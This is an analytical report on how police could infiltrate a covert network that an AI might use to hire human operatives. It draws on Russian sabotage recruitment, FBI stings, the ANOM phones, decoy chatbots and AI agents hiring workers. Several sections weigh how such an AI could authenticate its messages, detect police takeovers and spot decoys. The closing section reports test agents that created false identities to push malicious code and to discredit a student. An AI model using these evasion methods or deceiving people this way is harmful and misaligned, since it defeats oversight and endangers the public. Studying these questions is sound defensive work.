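Arrest figures have the same problem. Poland's internal security agency, the ABW, reported 62 arrests in espionage cases over two years. Polskie Radio's *Estonia says it thwarted record 16 Russian agents and collaborators last year* (2026) gives Estonia's figure for 2025. Neither figure is a count of saboteurs hired online. The IISS figures for Poland are more useful because they connect arrests to incidents. In the year to September 2026, 16 of 29 incidents (55%) ended in arrests.

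### How the plots came to light

These counts don't record how the authorities discovered each plot, so the share that infiltration stopped is unknown. According to Hvylya, security services had foiled 21 of the 110 incidents in an earlier version of ICCT's database. Even if infiltration accounted for all 21, it stopped only 19% of those incidents. The share of all plots could be higher, because services have good reason not to announce the ones they stop through informants.

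In the best-documented case, police made their arrests after the act. The judge's remarks on Earl and the others rely on CCTV, messages and phones, and mention no informant or undercover officer, although any officer could have answered Privet Bot's advertisements. When police investigate only afterwards, recruits who live abroad can leave before they are arrested. According to ICCT, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025 and went straight back to Belarus.

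Other plots failed at an earlier stage. Serbian police made arrests in June 2026 after a tip from German intelligence and other agencies, according to The Insider, and Romanian and Polish authorities jointly stopped a plan to post incendiary parcels in October 2025. Estonia's security service said that most of those it caught in 2025 were ordinary people stopped at an early stage. Early arrests could come from informants, intercepted messages or people who reported being approached, and agencies rarely say which. Police have also caught volunteers by posing as the Russian handler, which shows how well volunteers check who is hiring them but not how well the Russians vet recruits.

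### Easy to enter, with little to see

Suppose a handler hires 60 people without screening them, three for each of 20 jobs, and 5% of applicants are plants. The chance of at least one plant among the 60 is 95%. But on average only about three of the 20 jobs will include a plant, and the other 17 can go ahead.

An undercover officer who answers an advertisement may also learn very little, since he might see only one task, one Telegram account and one payment. Hans-Jakob Schindler, quoted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), says that agents hired for a single purpose understand little about the Russian structures behind them. The officer can prevent the attack he was hired to carry out, but the person who recruited him can open a new account.

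The word "disposable" exaggerates this protection. Kevin Riehle (2026) objects to it because it distracts from unidentified agents who are moving on to harder work. Schuurman's data support his objection. More than a third of the agents took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. About 90% of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person. Schuurman's full paper, *Russia's low-level agents*, adds that Russian officers have sometimes exposed their links to the agents through careless security. An infiltrator who lasts for several jobs could therefore learn a good deal.

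It is hard for an officer to last that long. Handlers give larger jobs to people who have completed smaller ones, and an officer might photograph a station, but he can't burn down an occupied building to earn the next assignment. The work becomes a test like the one al-Sudani set for Lutchman, except that the handler sees the result before offering anything larger. In a Lithuanian case in ICCT's database, the network sent a Cuban to inspect the damage. An informant who is already a criminal may get further than an officer, but the agency running him then faces the problem the FBI had with Rowe.

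The ABW says that Russia's services are moving from one-time recruits towards organised crime. Their networks may therefore become harder for an undercover officer to join too, because gangs know their own members. But police may already have informants inside the gangs.

An AI could copy Russia's cheap way of hiring saboteurs, but it might not be able to share Russia's indifference to discovery. European governments have blamed Moscow for sabotage for years without reaching the officers who order it. If an AI depends on keeping its recruitment secret, one recruit who takes his messages to the police could do it serious damage, even if he has seen only one task.

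## Authorities posing as the remote handler

Dylan Earl, who organised the London warehouse fire, knew Privet Bot only as an account that sent him messages. If the police had gained control of that account, they could have given him his next mission, and he would have had little reason to doubt it. This reverses ordinary infiltration, because the authorities direct the operative in the handler's place. The authorities did this with Naa'imur Rahman, whose supposed Islamic State handlers were undercover officers.

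A recruit who has never met his handler can check a new message only against what he has already seen, such as the account name, the writing style and references to earlier conversations. If the authorities answer him before the real handler does, he has nothing to check their messages against. If they take over later, they can imitate the handler's old messages.

### Jonathan Toebbe asks for a signal

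In April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer who worked on submarine reactors, mailed a package to a foreign government. It contained a sample of confidential documents, a letter for the country's military intelligence agency, and a memory card with instructions for replying by encrypted email. The country gave the package to the FBI. American officials kept the country's name secret, but the NZ Herald identified it as Brazil.

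Van Tromp's *Criminal Complaint* (2021), which includes an affidavit by an FBI agent, quotes much of the correspondence that followed. In December 2020 the FBI wrote to Toebbe under the name "Bob", and he replied as "Alice". When the undercover agent suggested that a friend could bring him a gift, Toebbe refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in cryptocurrency to prove that the buyer was genuine. He also refused to leave documents at a place the buyer had chosen. In April 2021 he wrote that an adversary might have intercepted his first message and be trying to expose him. The FBI was trying to expose him, but it had received the message from Brazil rather than intercepting it.

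Toebbe then asked for a physical signal, such as a flag on the roof of the country's building in Washington, which he could look for as a tourist over a holiday weekend. The agent agreed, and at the end of May the FBI placed a signal inside a Brazilian government building, where Toebbe could see it from the street. The NZ Herald points out that the FBI could not have done this without Brazilian officials' help. Toebbe wrote that he had seen the signal and was now comfortable revealing that he lived near Baltimore.

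Toebbe's test was sensible, since an FBI agent acting alone could hardly have put a signal in another country's building. But it could only show that the sender had Brazil's help. Suppose Toebbe had thought there was a 50% chance that the buyer was genuine, 25% that it was the FBI working with Brazil, and 25% that it was the FBI alone. The signal ruled out only the last possibility, so the chance of a genuine buyer should have risen to 67%. The Trust's border crossings had misled émigrés in the same way.

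In June the FBI paid Toebbe $10,000, and he left a memory card in half a peanut butter sandwich at a site in West Virginia that agents were watching. After another $20,000, he supplied the password. But in a letter at the next drop, he wrote that American agents might spend $10,000 or $20,000 on bait but would never deliver $100,000, and that the payments so far were just what an adversary would offer. The FBI paid him $70,000 for the next card, which brought the total to $100,000. By then he imagined that he might one day share a bottle of wine with his handler.

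Toebbe had also arranged to prove his own identity if he ever had to go back to his old email account. He would end with "Sincerely" instead of "Yours truly" to show that he was not writing under duress. British agents in the Netherlands had used deliberate mistakes for the same purpose. Toebbe's check protected his handler from impostors, but it could not show him that the authorities were posing as his handler.

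In October 2021, agents arrested Toebbe and his wife Diana, who had apparently acted as his lookout. Both pleaded guilty. The judge sentenced him to 19 years and 4 months and her to 21 years and 10 months, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*.

Jareh Dalke, who had worked at the National Security Agency for less than a month, tried to sell secrets to Russia in 2022. According to emptywheel's *FBI Seems to Be Collecting Offers to Spy for Russia* (2022), he hoped to confirm the buyer through a posting on an official website or a report in government-linked media. The FBI had arranged the signal with Brazil, but it could not have arranged either of these with Moscow. Dalke sent documents anyway, over a supposedly secure connection that the FBI had set up at a Denver railway station, according to The Dissenter's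 *Manufacturing Espionage*. He had large debts, which may have made him less careful.

The method also worked on Nathan Laatsch, despite his professional knowledge as an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division. In March 2025 he emailed an offer of classified information to a friendly foreign government. The FBI arrested him that May after he left material at an agreed location, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. These cases all come from prosecutions, which leave out anyone who became suspicious and stopped replying, so they show that the method can work on careful people but not how often it does.

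### Howard Phillips and the two "Russians"

Howard Phillips met his supposed handlers in person and still did not realise that they worked for the British authorities. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Howard Phillips* (Winchester Crown Court, 2025) describe him as a former insolvency practitioner in his sixties who had spent his savings and could not find well-paid work. In March 2024 he wrote identical letters to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian embassies under a false name, saying he had useful information. The British security services learned of the letters and contacted him.

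At the officers' request, Phillips left a USB stick in London with a note offering his services. They had already told him he was dealing with Russians. On 26 April he met two men calling themselves Dima and Sasha in a hotel room at London Bridge, where the officers recorded the conversation. He said he wanted enough money to be independent and that he was applying for a job with the UK Border Force. Dima later gave him £500, and he booked a hotel room and set up a phone for a supposed Russian visitor. Without being asked, he gave them the home telephone number of Grant Shapps, then the defence secretary, whom he had once known socially, and told them where Shapps kept a private plane. Police arrested Phillips on 16 May.

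Phillips asked for an advance payment as a sign of goodwill, but British officers could pay him as easily as Russian ones. He learned little from meeting the two men because he did not know what a Russian intelligence officer would be like. At his trial he said he had believed throughout that they were British. The jury rejected this, and his own messages contradicted it. He had suggested "Mother" as a code word for Moscow and written that he hoped Mother would show her appreciation for his work.

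The judge sentenced Phillips to seven years. His lawyer argued that there would have been no offence if the security services had not got involved, but the judge was sure that Phillips would then have dealt with real foreign agents. She thought he had arguably committed the offence as soon as he posted the letters. An operative who makes the first approach therefore has a weaker claim to have been led into crime than one whom the authorities sought out.

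Posing as the handler also let the officers choose what Phillips did. They told him to book a hotel and buy a phone, whereas the FBI's informant Gary Thomas Rowe had to go along with whatever the Klan planned. But the officers learned nothing about Russian intelligence from Phillips, because no Russian was directing him. To learn about a real handler, they would have needed to take over an operative who already had one.

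### ANOM

The authorities can also leave the handler alone and control the channel. The operative then gets instructions from his real handler, and the police read them. The FBI did this with ANOM, a company it secretly ran that sold encrypted phones to criminals.

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold similar phones. According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, the FBI persuaded one of Phantom Secure's employees to become an informant and act as the front for a new company, ANOM. ANOM's phones sent a copy of every message to a server in another country, which regularly passed the data to the FBI. The U.S. Justice Department's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* compares this to a blind carbon copy on an email. The phones reached Australia in October 2018, though the Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI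 hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021) dates the launch to October 2019. The service ran until 7 June 2021.

Criminals recommended ANOM to each other, and they were sincere. One distributor, Aurangzeb Ayub, had been in prison in Dubai for selling such phones. He told customers that ANOM was better than EncroChat and Sky ECC, two rival services that the authorities took down in 2020 and 2021. ANOM gained customers because of those takedowns. Distributors also wiped phones remotely after police seized them, so the security features seemed to work as advertised. Buyers could not tell from any of this whether the phone was copying their messages.

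The FBI collected more than 27 million messages from over 12,000 devices, used by more than 300 criminal groups in about 100 countries. Authorities counted 800 arrests in June 2021. The total had reached about 1,200 by February 2025, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. That is about one arrest for every ten devices, though some people probably used several devices. The department also says the operation prevented over 150 threats to life.

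Defendants have challenged the evidence in several countries, mostly without success:

- **United States.** Eight of the 17 distributors charged in San Diego had been extradited by February 2025, and all eight pleaded guilty. The court had refused to exclude the messages, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, did not apply to these defendants.
- **Australia.** Two defendants argued that police had illegally intercepted their messages. They lost in the lower courts, but in November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear their appeal. Parliament then passed a law that treats the messages as never having been intercepted. The High Court of Australia's *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025) upheld the law and ended the appeal, so the court never had to decide whether the copying was interception.
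- **Germany.** The Federal Court of Justice, in BGH (2025), considered whether courts could use ANOM data obtained from the United States, and allowed it. The Constitutional Court declined to take up a convicted man's complaint that September. Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* ("Trust instead of the rule of law"), object that both courts trusted an unnamed EU country to have collected the messages properly, which left the defence unable to test whether it had.

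### How an AI handler could prove its identity

Police who had an AI's old messages could use another language model to copy the style, and software can clone a voice from recordings. Toebbe could ask for a signal in an embassy window, but an AI has no embassy to signal from. Many recruits might not know they were working for an AI. If a recruit thinks he works for a delivery company, officers only need to pose as the company.

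Cryptography offers a better proof. The AI could create a pair of linked numbers, keep one secret as its private key, and give the other to each recruit as a public key. It would sign each message with the private key, and the recruit's phone would check the signature with the public key. In practice, nobody without access to the private key could produce a valid signature. After a takeover, police might send an operative a warning, as they did LockBit's affiliates. If the AI wrote to deny it, a valid signature would show that the denial came from whoever held the original key.

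But a signature does not show who holds the key. The memory card in Toebbe's package included a private key for "Bob", the handler he hoped to acquire, so anyone with the card could have signed messages as Bob. Van Tromp does not say whether the FBI used the key, but a valid signature would have proved only that the sender had access to the card's contents. Similarly, if police make the first contact while posing as the AI, they can give the recruit a public key of their own, and all their later signatures will be valid.

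The authorities might also seize the AI's private key, as they seized LockBit's decryption keys. The AI could store the key on a separate, better-protected machine, but some system would still need access to the key to sign messages. Police who controlled that system could use it to sign their own messages without copying the key.

Signatures are also useless if recruits don't check them. Phillips never asked the two officers for proof of identity, and somebody paid a small sum to photograph a station may not bother either. Suppose police replace the handler of 40 operatives, each of whom has a 5% chance of checking. There is an 87% chance that at least one will notice. But if the operatives don't know one another and have only one address for the handler, anyone who notices can report it only to the police, who now control that address. He could warn the AI only if he had another way to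 reach it.

An AI might instead notice that an operative had stopped answering. It could keep track of hundreds of conversations more consistently than a human handler, but recruits also go quiet because they lose interest or lose their phones. Suppose that each month 20% of ordinary recruits stop replying and police take over another 2% of all recruits, who also go silent. Only about 9% of the silent recruits would be police takeovers, so an AI that abandoned every silent recruit's cell would mostly be reacting to ordinary dropouts. The police could also avoid the silence by persuading the operative to keep replying, which would make him a double agent.

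None of these checks would reveal a channel like ANOM, where both the messages and the senders were genuine. A signature shows who sent a message but not who else has read it. An AI could examine a messaging app's code more thoroughly than most drug traffickers could, and might find a hidden function that copies messages, but it would still have to trust the operative's phone.

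## Cover identities under digital tracing, and automated decoys

An officer who poses as an online handler may never have to show his face or explain his past, but one who joins a network as a recruit usually does. He therefore needs a cover identity, which is a false identity supported by records that a suspicious person could check. Cover identities have become harder to maintain because real people now leave many records that an invented person lacks. Police and researchers have begun using decoy personas, which are fictitious people who exist only online and whom software can often run.

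### Why an invented past is hard to keep up

A 40-year-old who applies for work as a courier has probably appeared in friends' photographs, lived at several addresses, and given his details to companies that later leaked them. An undercover officer's false identity has no such history unless somebody prepared it long ago. The officer also can't delete his real past. Face recognition may match the photograph he uses as a courier to one from his wedding, and a phone he takes home at night may connect the two identities.

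A cover story is more likely to fail the more records it can be checked against. If a false identity has a 95% chance of passing any one check, and the checks are independent, it has a 60% chance of passing ten and an 8% chance of passing fifty. Few human recruiters would run fifty checks on a courier, but software could do so easily.

Even governments that can issue genuine passports have trouble protecting cover identities from digital tracing. In September 2018 Britain charged two Russians, travelling as Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, with poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal. Within weeks, journalists at Bellingcat and The Insider published what they said were the men's real names, which they had found partly by searching leaked Russian databases. One man's passport file had no record of him before 2009.

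According to the US Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the FBI sorts the data that can expose its work into five groups: cameras and physical observation, signals from phones and other devices, financial records, travel records, and online activity. Removing names from the data may not help much. The audit cites a 2015 finding by MIT researchers that four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90% of the time.

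The audit's worst example dates from 2018, when the FBI was working on the case of the Mexican drug trafficker known as El Chapo. Someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker, who watched the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker obtained the official's call records and phone locations, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to the agent, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential sources and witnesses. The inspector general blacked out much of the public version, which does not include the number of deaths.

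In another case, the head of an organised crime family suspected that an employee was an informant and searched the employee's call records for numbers that might belong to the police.

### Officers with false names and informants with real ones

Neither of these cases involved a false identity. The FBI official worked openly at the embassy, and the crime boss already knew his employee. The sources were in danger because of their contact with the FBI.

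Tracing therefore threatens undercover officers more than informants. Both have to hide their contact with the police, but an officer also has to hide his real past. Dan Chappel, the FBI's main informant in the Whitmer case, joined the Wolverine Watchmen before he spoke to the bureau, so even a perfect search of his history when he joined would have shown him to be a genuine recruit.

But an informant's risk of exposure grows with each meeting. Stakeknife had nearly 500 meetings with his handlers. If each had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a trace that someone later noticed, the chance of at least one such trace would have been about 39%. An informant in an AI's network might never need to meet his handlers, since he could send them copies of his messages. That would remove much of the risk from cameras and phone locations, though the authorities would still have to protect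 their own records of him.

Mulligan explains that surveillance still has limits because no system can investigate every paper cup dropped in a city, even though a spy may have left a memory card inside one. But a security service can investigate every cup dropped by a known or suspected intelligence officer. Mulligan concludes that cover will matter more as AI improves, and that the CIA should make more use of officers with no visible link to the government. A leak of officers' names would also do more damage than it once would have.

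How much of this applies to an AI recruiter depends on the data it can get. It could buy commercial records and search social media, but the cartel also had access to a city's cameras. An AI that couldn't break into such systems would know much less about an applicant than the cartel knew about the FBI official.

The FBI was slow to prepare. In December 2022, the inspector general warned the FBI that its response was disjointed, and the FBI set up a team of senior executives to find its weaknesses. The team's written analysis was one page long and covered three of its six assigned categories. The FBI later said this was only an outline. It now requires all employees to take a 45-minute course, but the advanced courses remain optional and have few places. Local police have the same problem with fewer resources. MS-ISAC's *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), from an American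 organisation that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, covers their exposure through phones, social media, online databases, radios and Bluetooth devices.

Sherman (2025), in *Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance Demands Broader Data Protections*, argues for protecting data more widely. Protecting everyone's data, not just officers', makes practical sense because if officers were the only people missing from commercial databases, their absence would identify them.

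### Sweetie and its successor

A decoy persona avoids some of these problems because it has no real person's past to hide. The best-known example is Sweetie, a lifelike computer-generated figure that the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes presented in 2013 as a 10-year-old girl in the Philippines. The charity wanted to find adults who would pay children to perform sexual acts on camera. BBC's *Computer-generated 'Sweetie' catches online predators* describes a researcher logging on to a chat room as Sweetie from a warehouse outside Amsterdam, and men contacting her within seconds.

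About 20,000 people approached Sweetie in ten weeks. The charity identified 999 men and one woman from 71 countries and gave the information to Interpol, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Virtual Sweetie Uncovered 1000 Sexual Predators, Group Says*. HuffPost's *1,000 Paedophiles Using Child Sex Websites Identified By Computer-Generated Girl 'Sweetie'* reports that the researchers found their names through Google, Facebook and other sources, without hacking anyone's computer.

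The charity identified about one in 20 of the people who approached Sweetie. The share who would have paid may be higher, because the charity could have failed to identify many of them. Police still had to build cases against the people it did identify. The first conviction, in Australia, came in 2014.

Researchers had to operate Sweetie themselves, which limited how many conversations they could hold. Terre des Hommes later developed Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot meant to talk to many suspects without a human operator. Legal scholars who studied the project noted that some countries' laws required a real child as the victim, so a conversation with software might not be a crime there. The widely quoted results all come from the original Sweetie, so they don't show how well the automated version worked.

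### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police a set of AI personas called Overwatch. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which draws on public records, reports that police departments near the Mexican border are paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The company advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks by text message and social media, for uses including work on border security, school safety and human trafficking.

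Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online* describes Massive Blue's $360,000 contract with Pinal County, Arizona. The county bought up to 50 personas and constant monitoring of websites and social media, or $7,200 per persona if it used all 50. Massive Blue's examples of personas include a 14-year-old boy, a pimp, a college protester, an "external recruiter for protests", and a 25-year-old from Michigan who speaks a Yemeni dialect of Arabic.

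Overwatch had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the company refused to say which departments used it or how many arrests it had contributed to, saying that disclosure might endanger investigations and victims. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the personas fool criminals or only collect conversations, though police have reasons to keep undercover work secret, and a persona might provide useful information without leading to an arrest.

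### Chatbots that keep scammers talking

Researchers have measured decoys much more carefully in work on online fraud. They use language models to pose as victims and try to get scammers to reveal the bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets that would receive the money.

In an early trial, *ScamChatBot* (Acharya, Sautter et al., 2024) posted about 19,000 messages from invented people locked out of their accounts, and waited for scammers to offer help. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that emailed known scammers. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler et al., 2025) built personas for slower scams in which the criminal first befriends the victim. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) is the most relevant to recruitment because its personas answered fake job offers.

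| Trial | Period | Scammers who talked to the decoys | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and colleagues | November 2023 to March 2024 | 450 | Payment details, after about seven exchanges on average |
| Siadati and colleagues | Five months | 1,285 of 2,638 contacted | Bank accounts used to receive stolen money, in 466 cases |
| Spokoyny and colleagues | July and August 2025 | 568 | Web links, payment details or similar information in 16.9% of the longer conversations |
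| Pitumpe and Rahmati | April 2025 to January 2026 | 1,901 of 7,028 contacted | 354 cryptocurrency wallets, linked to about $12.3 million in losses |

These conversations lasted about ten and a half days on average in the trial by Siadati and colleagues, with a median of 4.4 days. Half of the scammers who disclosed an account did so within 3.3 days. Spokoyny and colleagues kept one scammer talking for 46 days and spent at most about $2 a day on the language model.

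Human editing made little difference to the results. When the model's emails were sent unchanged, 17.8% of the approaches obtained an account, compared with 17.3% when people could edit them. People still read every email before it was sent, so this did not test the model without supervision. In the trial of fake job offers, people also took over when the model's replies sounded artificial.

The decoys had more trouble when scammers wanted something other than text. Scammers asked for a selfie in about a fifth of the conversations that Spokoyny and colleagues analysed. The system could send artificial selfies, but it could not make a video call or record a voice message. Some scammers in the earlier trial demanded live video or a phone call. Even the text conversations needed real phones and SIM cards for the messaging accounts. The 37 personas shared first names so that they could use just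 eight WhatsApp accounts.

Scammers are also easier to draw out than a careful recruiter would be. They lose little by talking to one more person, and they must reveal an account to get paid. An AI recruiter would usually send money rather than receive it, but it would still have to tell a decoy what the job was. A decoy that accepted a job might learn an address, a date or the source of a payment.

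### If the recruiter looks for decoys

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modelled what happens when scammers try to spot the decoys. The scammer starts with an estimate of how likely the other person is to be genuine and updates it after each reply. If the estimate starts at 70% and the scammer gets a reply that a decoy is twice as likely to give as a real victim, it falls to about 54%. After enough such replies, the scammer gives up before revealing an account.

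With the model's starting assumptions, decoys obtain an account in 22.9% of conversations. If only the scammers improve, this falls to 2.4%. If the decoys also become better at imitating victims, it can rise to 36.7%. The researchers say this favours defenders when both sides improve at the same pace. But the 36.7% figure came from setting the decoys' imitation at 0.75 and the scammers' detection at 0.5, on scales from zero to one. The decoys were also ahead at the earlier steps, so "the same pace" overstates how evenly the two sides improved.

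In the researchers' model, as decoys rise from 5% to 80% of the people a scammer meets, the scammer's success rate falls from 39.4% to 3.5%, because scammers become suspicious and leave. Scamming stops being profitable when the share of decoys reaches somewhere between 55% and 60%. The researchers assumed most of the model's values, and they present these thresholds as properties of the model, not as forecasts.

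Scammers in the model still get money from about half of the real victims they meet until decoys are very common. The decoys hurt them mainly by wasting their time. An AI recruiter could hold many conversations at once, so decoys might slow it down less than they slow a human criminal, whose hours are limited. Decoys would still use up its computing power and any money it paid them in advance.

### Many faces but no bodies

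Decoys could make up most of an AI's applicants without getting far into its network. Suppose 98 genuine people and two undercover officers answer an advertisement for couriers, and the police add 100 decoys. This raises the share of applicants working for the authorities from 2% to 51%. If the first job is to collect a parcel, none of the decoys can do it, and the share falls back to 2%. By then the police may have learned about 100 parcels, but they have only two people inside the network.

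Police could send an officer to collect a parcel in a decoy's name. The officer would have to match the decoy's photographs and story, and would face the same tracing as any other undercover officer. The software could communicate with recruiters anywhere, but the police would also need officers near each job.

Even with software, a long history is hard to produce quickly. The authorities could create accounts years in advance and have them post about football or the weather. They could also invent friends for each persona, but these would be no more independent than the sub-agents whom the double agent Garbo invented to deceive the Germans. An informant already has real former classmates and colleagues who are independent of the authorities.

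How much a short online history matters depends on what genuine applicants' accounts look like. The scammers who talked to the personas built by Spokoyny and colleagues had accounts with a median age of 60 days and 18 followers. In such a setting, a new account with few followers is normal. An AI that rejected everyone with a short online history might lose many of the people it wanted, especially if they had opened new accounts to hide illegal work.

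The decoys would also get some protection from other applicants who lie. Mulligan expects language models to produce more fabricators, people who invent valuable information or connections to get money from an intelligence service. Keeping up such a story used to take unusual skill, but a model can now supply the background and forge the documents. If an AI found that an applicant's story was false, that would not show whether he was a police decoy or a fabricator seeking an advance payment.

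### Privacy, innocent contacts and evidence

The strongest privacy concern about Overwatch is its use against people not suspected of a crime. Its proposed targets included "college protesters" and political activists, although Pinal County paid for it with a grant for fighting human trafficking. The FBI's informants collected information about lawful political activity in the 1960s, but each informant could attend only a limited number of meetings. One department with 50 personas could talk to thousands of people, and some of those people would reveal things about friends who had never spoken to a persona.

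Decoys will also contact innocent people. If a system contacts 100,000 people, 100 of whom work for an AI recruiter, and flags 95% of the recruits and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 95 recruits and 999 innocent people. Investigators would then have to look into all 1,094 people or ignore most of the flags.

The scam researchers took this risk seriously. Spokoyny and colleagues waited for strangers to make contact, had a person approve the first ten exchanges with each one, and stopped writing if the other side stopped. Acharya and colleagues excluded verified accounts and official support services. Pitumpe and Rahmati took a larger risk by writing first, mostly to numbers that members of the public had reported. Of these, 692 were landlines, so some reports may have named somebody else's number that the scammer had faked.

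Having decoys wait for contact is safer for the public, but it would be harder to do against an AI recruiter that advertises and waits for applicants. The decoys would have to answer advertisements, some of them from honest employers.

Conversations with a decoy may also make poor evidence. A complete transcript is better than an officer's memory, but a defence lawyer can't cross-examine software about why it wrote what it did. A model told to keep a suspect interested might also propose a crime that no officer had approved, which would invite an entrapment defence. Police could reduce these problems by keeping the model's instructions and rejected drafts, and by having an officer approve each message and answer for it in court. Approving each message would limit how many conversations they could run at once, reducing the scale that made the software attractive.

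Separate agencies could also end up investigating each other's fake identities. If one department runs a fake protester and another runs a fake recruiter for protests, the two may have a long and incriminating conversation even though neither is a real person.

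## AI agents that hire people

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents hire people openly. Workers create a profile, apply for a task and send proof that they have done it. The site holds the payment in escrow until the employer approves the work. The two sides never need to meet, as with the jobs that Russian handlers offer over Telegram. In December 2026, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles and let customers have their AI agent choose the worker.

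### What the listings asked for

In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar analysed the 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, and employers had filled fewer than 3% of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. Two coders independently judged which listings posed a security risk, and Mehta and Deshkumar sorted these into six classes of abuse.

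| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier and recording the location |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as somebody else |
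| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |

Most of the abusive listings paid less than $25. The study's summary gives that figure as the price of abuse, but it is the median for all listings. The reconnaissance class is broad enough to include phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours and bringing a cold drink to a man outside a club in Barcelona. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that a human had reviewed the drink request before an AI agent posted it. But the listing, which Krook quotes, describes the man as the agent's own user, so he would have learned of the request when the drink arrived, if not before.

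Seven simple rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%), and only one flag was wrong. One rule flagged requests to move contact or payment off the site, and another flagged listings offering many places at low pay. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that even basic screening would have caught the worst listings, and that the site apparently had none. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers tested them on listings they had already read and labelled. The six classes add up to only 35 listings, so at least 16 of the 51 correct flags were for listings outside them.

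The rules are suited to catching bulk fraud. An AI hiring one person to collect a parcel or rent a room could write a listing that breaks none of them.

### Who posted the tasks

Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) reached the site through channels meant for software. Of these, 52 came through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and 47 came through a standard connection for AI agents. The other 204 listings came from ordinary web browsers.

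A listing from a software channel may not come from an AI acting on its own. A person can use an API directly, write a short program that posts listings on a schedule, or tell an AI agent exactly what to post. An AI agent can also post through a web browser, which would make its listings look as if a person had posted them. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound for automated posting, but the share from autonomous AIs could be higher or much lower.

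The paper reports good evidence of automation. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another system told workers to send their results to an address that only worked on the poster's own computer, which makes sense if a program was collecting the answers. But a person may have set up these programs and known exactly what the programs were doing.

The site's labels gave workers almost no help, because they described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the software channels. Workers also saw only their own task, not what it was for.

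Later labels were more varied but no easier to check. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Posters were labelled as human on 676 listings (87%) and as agents or bots on 72 (9%), and those 72 came from 20 displayed names. The 9% is based on labels and February's 32.7% on channels, so the difference does not show that automation fell. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, said in October that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, according to Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*.

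Workers who are told that an AI hired them may have been hired by a person. Pérez Colomé describes someone who was paid $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." A Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had posted the task himself.

### False identities in a British test

The clearest case of AI agents deceiving real people without being told to comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well agents could solve a hacking challenge. Its *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

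In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the people who approve changes to the project, but that person refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, had warned the project about the code, and that the agent then tried to discredit him from another false account. Demir had not infiltrated the operation; the agent had made its approach in public, where anyone with the relevant knowledge could examine it.

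AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the agents could not solve the challenge within its limits, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this error. AISI could not be sure when the agents understood that the people were real. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had asked the system to hack and it had hacked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research company Apollo Research, was more worried, because agents from several developers had now chosen methods that nobody had authorised. The case is just as relevant to recruitment if Mitchell is right, because an agent with no aims of its own may still start deceiving people when somebody else can help or block its task.

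Still, the agent was trying to trick someone into approving code, and it did not hire anyone. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI recruiting people against its operators' wishes. AISI saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), one of the later reports about OpenAI's agents, describes access to websites, which is not recruitment.

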